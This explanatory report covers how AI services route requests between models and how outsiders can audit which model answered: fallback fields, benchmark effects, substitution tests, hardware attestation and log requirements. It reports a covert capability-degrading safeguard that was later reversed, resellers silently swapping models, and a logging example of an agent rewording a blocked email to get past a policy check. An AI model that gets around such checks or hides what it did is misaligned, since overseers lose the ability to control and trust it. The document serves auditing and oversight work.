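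Outside experts could only guess at how GPT-5's router worked. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed it sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which could explain contradictions within an answer, but he could not confirm this. William Falcon of Lightning AI pointed out that GPT-4 might also have used a router without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-5 had a router, but this disclosure did not identify which model produced any particular answer.

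The router moved people to reasoning models as well as to cheaper ones. According to Altman's figures, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it raised the share of users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Many people had apparently never chosen a reasoning model themselves.

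In October 2025, an updated version of the default model, GPT-5 Instant, took over sensitive conversations from the reasoning models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model before and after the update on deliberately difficult conversations. Where users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the August version stayed within OpenAI's policies in 27.3% of cases and the October version in 92.6%. For unhealthy emotional dependence, the figures were 50.7% and 97.6%. The answer a distressed person received could therefore depend heavily on which version replied. The addendum contains no scores for the reasoning models, so it does not show how much the earlier routing helped.

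In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic model switching for users of its free and cheapest paid plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. It told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives cost-cutting as the motive in its headline, and both may have played a part. The change also ended the special routing of distressed users on those plans, according to The Decoder. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests. The company announced the change in its release notes, which users would have had to seek out.

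Other subscribers kept automatic switching for longer, but it became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced the menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved the automatic option into a settings panel, according to a copy of its announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI's release notes, the menu would not include GPT-5.4 mini, the model used after someone reaches a usage limit, so paying users could receive that model but not select it.

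According to *ChatGPT Models Explained*, a third-party guide from AI Toolbox, automatic switching ended for Plus and Pro chats on 14 September 2026. This is consistent with OpenAI's help page for GPT-6, which describes users choosing how much ChatGPT thinks. If the guide is right, little of the 2025 router remained by late 2026, at least for choosing between quick and slow answers.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI brought the tone of quick and slow answers closer together. It said this would make a move to higher effort feel like the same model taking more time. Many people will find this more pleasant to use, but it also removes one of the few signs that could make a user suspect a change of model, a sudden change of style.

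### Claude Fable 5: a visible switch and a hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. Some press accounts confused two of these safeguards, which worked in very different ways.

One was a visible fallback, in which classifiers checked every request and those flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice identified the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to flag too much. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after launch.

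The other safeguard was hidden and involved no switch. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier AI models, such as building systems for training or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since replaced the original description, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes it. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. It listed three possible methods:

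- Prompt modification: changing the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors: adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: using a small set of additional trained weights to change how the model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

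The hidden limit would have been the harder of the two for an auditor to deal with. Even an integrator that kept every word it sent might not have known what text the model received. A record of which model answered would not have helped either, because Fable 5 would have been both the model requested and the model that answered.

In the system card, Anthropic said it restricted this work because it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that rule against those most willing to break it. Anthropic explained why it hid the restriction in a later statement, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard for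 weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their arguments. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic would advance the frontier and concentrate power by still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. According to Understanding AI, other critics worried that academics could no longer test the model reliably or use it for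 research in the public interest.

Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false alarms because of the change.

The change answered the objection to secrecy but not Howard's, since the restriction remained. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's reasons for the restriction legitimate but the concealment a serious mistake. The case against concealment seems stronger. Anthropic's argument about probing is plausible, because someone who can see a block can reword a request until it gets through. But a legitimate researcher who triggered the hidden limit by accident would have received a worse answer with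 no reason to doubt it or complain. Anthropic would then not have received the complaints that could have shown whether false alarms really were rare.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is one source of the confusion between the two safeguards. It describes the hidden limit as a switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic introduced that switch later, as the visible replacement. The current system card could easily mislead readers in the same way, because its main description now covers only the visible version. The change log, dated 11 June, records the replacement, and a later passage mentions that the first version modified the model's capabilities while it was running.

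On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. The model returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Visible switching has since expanded. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes it for three Fable versions. Biology and frontier AI requests go to Claude Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and the conversation stays with the second model unless the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now also have fallback models.

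The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A document that an orchestration layer retrieves could therefore change which model answers, even if the user's question is harmless. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is also working on using signals of an account's trustworthiness for the Opus models. An investigator who sends the same request from a different account might then get a different model.

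### Reading the API record

A business that uses Claude through the API gets a refusal instead of an automatic switch to another model, unless it has set up a fallback. The notice of a switch goes to the business's software, not to a person. If the mortgage assistant ran on Fable 5, the bank's customer would learn of a change of model only if the software company chose to display the notice.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide that Anthropic published on launch day, show what the software receives. In their example, the request names Fable 5 and gives Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A classifier blocks Fable 5 before it writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers. Three parts of the response record this (a token is a word or part of a word):

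| Field | Content in the example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | Opus 4.8 | The model that finally answered |
| `fallback` block | From Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | The point where one model takes over from another |
| `usage.iterations` | Fable 5: 408 tokens in, 0 out. Opus 4.8: 412 in, 264 out | Each attempt and the model that made it |

Searching for the second field misses some fallbacks. After a switch, the API stores for about an hour which model served the conversation. If the next request also allows fallbacks, the API can send it straight to that model. This practice, called sticky routing, avoids an attempt that would probably fail again. No model has declined the new request, so there is no handover and the response contains no `fallback` block.

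An invented conversation of three turns shows the effect. The software requests Fable 5 each time, and a classifier flags only the second message.

| Turn | Served model | `fallback` block | Fallback entry in `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fable 5 | No | No |
| 2 | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Opus 4.8 | No | Yes |

Counting `fallback` blocks would find only one of the two answers from Opus 4.8, and counting requested models would find neither. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend `usage.iterations` as the reliable check. On the third turn, that list has no entry for Fable 5 because the API never ran it, so the integrator has to keep its own copy of the request to know which model the software originally requested.

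Each sub-agent makes its own calls to the API, and when a classifier blocks a call, the fallback applies only to the agent that made it. The others stay on Fable 5. A lead agent could write its final answer on Fable 5 using calculations that a sub-agent did on Opus 4.8, and the record of the final answer alone would not show this. Each sub-agent's calls also need their own fallback setting. Without it, a blocked call returns a refusal, which the API delivers as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will not detect it.

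Two models can contribute to a single answer. If a classifier intervenes while Fable 5 is sending its answer piece by piece, the text already sent stays in place and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The first message in the stream names Fable 5, and only later entries identify Opus 4.8. If the software instead waits for the complete answer, the API drops the unfinished text and Opus 4.8 answers without receiving it.

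Accuracy statistics go wrong when they credit answers to the model requested instead of the model that answered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sends 1,000 questions to Fable 5 and that Opus 4.8 answers 80 of them. If Fable 5 is right 90% of the time and Opus 4.8 is right 70% of the time, the company will record 88.4% for "Fable 5". The error looks small because it is averaged over all 1,000 questions, but if those 80 were the only biology questions, the company's figure for Fable 5 on biology would describe Opus 4.8.

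The three fields still exist, and Anthropic has added to them since June. In the current version of *Refusals and fallback*, the `fallback` block includes a `trigger` that gives the reason for the switch and, where available, the category of the flagged content. The launch-day guide listed three categories: cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It had none for frontier AI development, as expected, since that safeguard did not produce refusals. Anthropic added that category after the reversal and later added one for general harms.

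Integrators can now also let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category. Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model in its API, but the response still identifies the model that answered. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation limited sticky routing to answers delivered in one piece, but it now also covers streamed answers.

A log can lack the reason for a switch even when the developer supplied it, because other software may not capture everything the API provides. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the requested and served models together and also detects turns affected by sticky routing. But according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the API does not report the category of the original refusal when a fallback succeeds. Anthropic's current documentation shows that it does. The most likely explanation is that UK AISI wrote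 its page for an earlier version of the API.

### The effect on benchmark scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how organisations that test AI models dealt with this problem as soon as Fable 5 came out. Some used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which switched between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded this in a separate log event, so they had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. Those who used the API had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure and letting Opus 4.8 try the question.

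Vals AI published Fable 5's results both with fallbacks and with refusals counted as failures. The scoring method made little difference on the overall index, where Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallbacks and 74.92% without, but it mattered a great deal on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score.

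Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, published only a blended score. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index, although Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. It reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

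Anthropic's score for Fable 5 also includes work by another model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and the older Opus 4.8 82.7%. Anthropic discloses in the system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, which helps explain why Fable 5 scored closer to Opus 4.8 than to Mythos 5.

Evaluators could use the logs to identify the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. For those tasks, The Batch goes too far in concluding that the safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's capabilities directly. But those tasks are not a fair sample of the whole test, because the classifiers determine which ones they are. The classifiers can also change at any time. After the July update began flagging more routine coding requests, a programmer using Fable 5 may have received Opus 4.8 more often than one would expect from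 the June scores.

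## Can an outsider check which model was used?

The `model` field in an API response is the seller's own statement about what it ran. A buyer can check that statement by testing the answers or, with some services, by verifying evidence signed by the hardware.

Some sellers name the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models more cheaply or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services in code behind 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting program, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this test. At two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

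A reseller that hides its suppliers can cheat more easily than a cloud platform with a contract and a reputation, so this failure rate probably does not apply to ordinary suppliers. The risk is still relevant to them because a bank may not know which gateways its software supplier uses, and a gateway can switch to a cheaper model without disclosing it (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*).

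### What counts as a different model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the problem formally. A seller advertises a specified model, *M*_spec, which gives each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* a probability *P*_spec(*y*|*x*). The service actually produces answers with probabilities *P*_actual(*y*|*x*). An auditor who sees only text has to decide between two hypotheses:

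- H₀: *P*_actual(*y*|*x*) = *P*_spec(*y*|*x*) for all the prompts that users send.
- H₁: the two differ for some of those prompts.

The seller may use the alternative model, *M*_alt, for only some requests. If it keeps the specified model for a share *p* of them, the auditor sees a mixture:

*P*_actual = *p* · *P*_spec + (1 − *p*) · *P*_alt

The closer *p* is to 1, the less the seller saves and the harder the substitution is to detect.

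H₁ covers at least three situations. The seller may run a different model, such as an older release or a smaller one. It may run the right model at lower numerical precision, for example with 8 bits per weight instead of 16. This practice, called quantisation, saves memory and usually changes the answers only slightly. Finally, the developer may update the model without changing its name.

The formal test can miss a silent update because the specified model has itself changed. An auditor who compares a reseller with the developer's own API will find no difference if both received the update. To detect the update, the auditor needs a record from before the change, such as saved answers to the same prompts.

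### Tests that use the answers

Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of test, mostly on open-weight models from 2024, and focused on quantisation. The table gives their results and the ways they say a seller could evade each test.

| Test | Result | How a seller can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy at telling full-precision from 8-bit versions, the same as guessing | Use a quantised version |
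| Ask the model what it is | Usually gives a family and developer; below 5% success on size and precision | Add a system prompt with another identity |
| Compare the distribution of answers with a reference | Weak for smaller models; at chance level for larger ones when 20% of answers came from an 8-bit version | Substitute only some requests |
| Compare benchmark scores | Scores for the two precisions were generally close | Recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model |
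| Compare token probabilities | The most sensitive method, but values vary with hardware and software | Stop supplying the probabilities |

The classifier is more accurate on other substitutions. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, the same approach was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same series.

The third test needs more explanation. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of samples. For any two answers, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. Then:

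MMD² = average match within the service's answers + average match within the reference answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to learn how large it can get by chance. Cai and colleagues warn that even a reputable seller running the right model can produce a large distance, because its serving software differs from the auditor's.

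Benchmarks have a similar problem. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit quantised version scored 77.84%. An auditor could not attribute a gap this small to quantisation without many repeated runs. A seller can also blame a lower score on an undisclosed temperature setting, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Hard questions show the differences between models more clearly. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that one reseller appeared to be using in its place. The two were within 2 percentage points on the science questions of GPQA, but on a mathematics competition GPT-4o mini scored 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%.

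Cai and colleagues call token probabilities the strongest software method. Their experiment measured how much the probabilities vary when the same model runs on different systems, so it gives no detection rate. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, and few sellers supply enough data. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic's returned none.

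Later tests do well at detecting a wholly different model. Zhang and colleagues tested their fingerprinting program on six services they built, three of them dishonest. It wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. The MMD test missed 18.67% of substitutions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask questions at the edge of what a model knows and compare the answers with those from the developer's official API, so the auditor does not need the weights. They detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money, with no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Because there were so few honest comparisons, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

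Confirming which model was used may not settle a complaint about quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

An outsider can easily ask "What model are you?", and the reply often contains the right family name. The model produces that name because its training or its prompt makes it likely, not because it can read a label on its own weights.

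Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI". All three then identified themselves correctly much less often, although some replies contradicted the instruction. Many ordinary products include such a line for branding, so a wrong name does not prove substitution. A dishonest seller can also recognise predictable questions about a model's identity and pass them to the genuine model.

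A model's account of its system prompt has the same weakness, as the uncertainty over Grok's supposedly verbatim instructions showed. An auditor can treat either answer as a reason to investigate further.

### API-TAIL: counting surprising answers

Honest sellers also change a model's answers by choosing sampling settings, penalising repetition and adding default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. A test that compares a service with a single reference set-up may therefore wrongly flag an honest seller. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a three-step test that tolerates these differences and still detects a seller that uses a substitute model for only a fraction of requests.

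The auditor first scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. This means running a copy of that model over the returned text and noting the probability it gives each token. The surprisal of token *t* is *s*ₜ = −log(probability), so an unlikely token has a high value. The model's probabilities also give the surprisal to expect at that position, *H*ₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The score for the whole answer is:

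*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer's total surprisal under the claimed model is 48, while the expected total is 30 with a standard deviation of 5. Then *z* is (48 − 30)/5, or 3.6. Answers generated by the claimed model should mostly score near 0.

The second step adjusts for the seller's settings. A higher temperature makes all the answers in a batch somewhat more surprising. The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects the whole batch, while individual answers from another model still stand out.

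In the third step, the auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and, for most tests, a default system prompt. The auditor then simulates audits of each set-up to find the count that an honest service would exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. For 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

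Suppose a seller uses a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests, so that on average 180 answers come from the claimed model and 20 from the substitute. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that 1% of the genuine answers and 30% of the substitute's score above 3. The expected number of answers scoring above 3 is then 180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.30 = 7.8. With a threshold of 5, the auditor flags the service at 6 or more, which would happen in about 80% of audits. If the seller substitutes only 5%, the expected count falls to 4.9 and the chance of detection to about 37%. An honest seller would have an expected count of 2 and would be flagged less than 2% of the time.

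Mei and colleagues measured the real rates for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Across 26 services they classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed answers from real APIs serving other models with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. The table shows how often a test of 200 requests detected cheating by a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, with default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

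| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from a third-party seller | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (different family) | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the detection rate in the first row from 69% to 93% but did not help in the second row, although both rows concern the same model. The difference presumably comes from how the two companies run the model, so an auditor cannot rely on one detection rate for each pair of models. Shorter answers made the test less sensitive. With a limit of 30 tokens, it caught 10% substitution in the first row's case only 33% of the time.

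Older tests did worse in the same comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that sends one ordinary prompt at a time, to keep a seller from recognising an audit and behaving honestly only while it lasts. Mei and colleagues adapted that test and the MMD test to tolerate the same legitimate set-ups. With 200 requests and short answers, neither adapted test detected any of the main 10% substitutions. The original designers might get better results from their methods.

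One API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). But the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders cannot use it to audit Claude or GPT models. The test also treats lower-precision versions of a model as legitimate, so by design it does not flag some changes that Cai and colleagues count as substitution.

System prompts limit the test further. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The legitimate set-ups included only one default system prompt, which evidently did not cover that case. If a bank ran the test through its mortgage assistant's chat window, the test would probably flag even the right model, because the template and retrieved documents would make the answers unlike the model's usual text. The software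 company could run the test properly, since it can send plain prompts straight to the model.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation uses signed evidence about the machine, rather than the model's answers, to check which model was used. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose memory other software, including that of the company running the machine, cannot read or change.

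Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the basic exchange. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once. The hardware computes a hash of the code in the protected area, which is a short value that changes if the code changes, and signs both with a secret key held in the chip:

σ = Sign(Hash(*Code*), nonce)

The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with the expected one. The nonce prevents a seller from reusing an old signature.

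This signature covers the program that runs the model but not the weights, which are a separate file. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to include them. The program computes a hash of the weights it loads and adds it to the signed evidence. The verifier can trust the hash because the program is open source and the signature shows that the program ran unmodified.

Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model from its public file. Outsiders have no such file for a proprietary model, but Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one set of weights and checking that the hash stays the same. This would expose a silent update, as well as quantisation if the lower-precision weights were in a new file.

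Prompts are harder to cover. The basic signature covers a system prompt that is part of the measured software, but not the mortgage assistant's template, which arrives with the request. To cover the template, the program would have to hash the full prompt and the answer and include both hashes in the evidence.

The slowdown from protected hardware seems moderate. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that its own checks and encryption added less than 10% to the GPU's processing time for each request, in addition to the slowdown from the protected hardware. Both tests used 8-billion-parameter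 models, so neither shows how much a frontier model spread over many GPUs would slow down.

Attestation also shifts the buyer's trust to the chip maker's keys and to the hardware's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. The evidence shows which program ran, but this helps only if someone has inspected that program.

### What attestation leaves out

If the small model in the mortgage example had run in a protected environment, the customer could have obtained proof that the right weights produced the answer. The proof would not have covered the classifier that mislabelled her question, the rule that chose the cheaper model or the origin of the instruction to assume no repayment charge.

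Most attested services protect the machine that runs the model and treat everything before it as a channel for encrypted data. OpenPcc's design leaves the load balancer and the component that distributes work outside the trusted area, which is sensible for privacy because they cannot read the request. An orchestration layer must read the request to choose a template, so encryption cannot replace checking its code. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) makes a similar point about Venice, an AI service whose requests pass through key checks, billing and two stages of routing. Ideally, all of these would be attested too.

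The orchestration layer can in principle be attested, because it is also software. The integrator would have to run it in a protected environment and let someone inspect the code and routing rules. The attestation would prove which rules ran, but an investigator would still need the logs to see what those rules did with a particular request.

### Who offers it in 2026

Cohere, a Canadian model developer, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, software on the customer's side checks the attestation evidence before sending any data, and each response includes a certificate covering the processors, the software and the policy used to check them. At launch, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere planned to publish the serving software. Cohere's documentation now describes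 the code as open source and reproducible, which means outsiders can rebuild it and compare the hashes.

Apple and Google use attestation in their private cloud services for consumers. *OpenPcc* points out that Apple both runs its service and makes the chips that attest to it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out a design, but *OpenPcc* describes it as an overview without software that others could deploy.

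Several smaller companies offer attested access to open-weight models, including NEAR AI, RedPill, Tinfoil, Venice and Chutes. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, tests such services every day. In its results from May 2026, only one of 22 entries passed all the automatic checks required for its type of service. Some of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as a timeout or a model that was no longer available, but there were also security problems:

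- NEAR AI's gateway accepted any up-to-date protected machine, whatever software that machine was running.
- RedPill's Phala models ran on a development version of the operating system that allowed the operator to log in remotely. The attestation was valid and accurately covered this insecure set-up.
- A checking tool from Phala read certificates from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures.

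Chutes warns its own customers about a related mistake, which is to treat evidence in the right format as if someone had verified it.

The registry also records a successful check. On 5 May 2026, a customer-side program caught a live substitution by comparing the attested model name with the requested one. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had silently replaced DeepSeek-V3.1. The check worked because the customer's software ran it instead of leaving it to the gateway.

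### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026), the seller publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. After each answer, the seller produces a proof that the computation matched the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Song argues that a signed receipt cannot replace this proof, because the party under suspicion signs it.

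The guarantee is partial because, to save work, the proof checks only a random sample of the computation. At the default setting, a seller could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples. Producing a proof is also slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, although checking one takes about 10 milliseconds. A bank could realistically request proofs for a few disputed answers, if the seller had kept the necessary data, but not for every message.

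The proof covers a hidden prompt that the seller has committed to, so it goes further than basic attestation. According to Song, however, it does not cover whether results from outside tools are true. Other models that contribute to an answer, such as classifiers, need their own commitments. In the mortgage example, the seller could prove that the small model processed the rate table correctly, but not that the table applied to the customer's mortgage.

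## What must a log contain to explain an output afterwards?

To explain an output, an investigator needs to know both which model ran and what instructions it received, and the instructions are available only if someone saved them at the time. Asking the same question again months later is a poor substitute, because the template, retrieved documents or routing rules may have changed, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

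A log is a file to which software adds an entry for each event. A trace links the entries for one request, so an investigator can follow it from the question to the answer. Many companies keep logs to find faults and control costs, but a log that serves those purposes may be useless in an audit.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an audit should reach, and write it as five items:

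*V* = (*s*, *c*, ν, *r*, σ)

Here *s* is the action under examination, *c* is its context, and ν is the verdict under a stated rule, either "comply" or "violate". The responsible component or chain of components is *r*, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each item depends on one condition, and each condition has two metrics.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
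| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity (RF): average share of the necessary fields kept for each action that appears |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of phases that the record shows, including retries, fallbacks and approvals. Gap burden (GB): total length of the missing phases |
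| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of rules that the record can decide. Audit detection latency (ADL): time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness (AC): share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth (ACD): average number of links recovered |
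| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength (IS): a scale from 0 to 3. Verification cost (VC): time needed to check the whole record |

The metrics come in pairs because a log can fail in two ways. A log that records every tool call but omits what the agent sent and received has an ACR of 1 and an RF close to 0. An LPC of 0.9 could mean one missing step or a thousand, and the gap burden shows which.

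Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains the lookup and the email but omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, the agent's reworded second attempt, and a person's approval of that attempt. An auditor who sees only the log cannot tell an ordinary email from one that got around the check.

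A system counts as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds chosen for that deployment. The other three (ADL, ACD and VC) measure how slow or laborious an audit would be. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a company could choose lenient ones and call its system auditable.

### A log for the mortgage assistant

The next table lists the fields that would let an investigator reconstruct steps 2 to 8 of the mortgage example. The last column shows an invented example of a log the software company might keep for ordinary debugging.

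| Step | Fields needed | Fields in the incomplete log |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Label the question | Question, label, confidence, classifier version | Question, label |
| 3. Choose the template | Template name, version, hash, who approved the version | Template name |
| 4. Retrieve the rate table | Search query, document ID, document version, retrieved text | Document ID |
| 5. Choose the model | Router version, scores, rule applied, requested model | Rule applied, requested model |
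| 6. Brief the sub-agent | Assembled prompt, served model, sampling settings, instructions written | None |
| 7. Calculate the saving | Assembled prompt, served model, sampling settings, tool calls with results | None |
| 8. Write the answer | Assembled prompt, served model, sampling settings, answer | Sampling settings, answer |

A log needs both the template's version number and a hash of its text, because an employee can edit a template and forget to change the version number, and the hash would reveal the edit. It also needs the assembled prompt, which is the finished text that readers could not see in xAI's published templates. Anyone who wants to run the prompt again will also need the sampling settings, such as temperature.

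The log also needs to record where each part of the assembled prompt came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the source and a hash of every segment of text that an agent takes in. With that record for step 6, an investigator could trace the assumption about charges from the sub-agent's prompt to the lead agent, and find the note under the rate table among the lead agent's inputs.

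Seven actions are relevant here, and five of them appear in the incomplete log:

ACR = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

Record fidelity averages over those five actions only. Each needs four fields:

RF = (2/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/4 + 2/4) / 5 = 0.40

To calculate lifecycle coverage, suppose the software company divides the work into four phases: preparing the request (steps 2 to 5), delegating (step 6), calculating (step 7) and answering (step 8). The log shows two of the four phases, so LPC is 0.5 and the gap burden is two steps.

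An ACR of 0.71 doesn't show that one of the two missing actions is step 6, where the false assumption became an instruction. RF has a similar limitation, because it gives a missing search query the same weight as a missing prompt. A company could raise its scores by adding the easy fields and still leave out the ones that explain errors.

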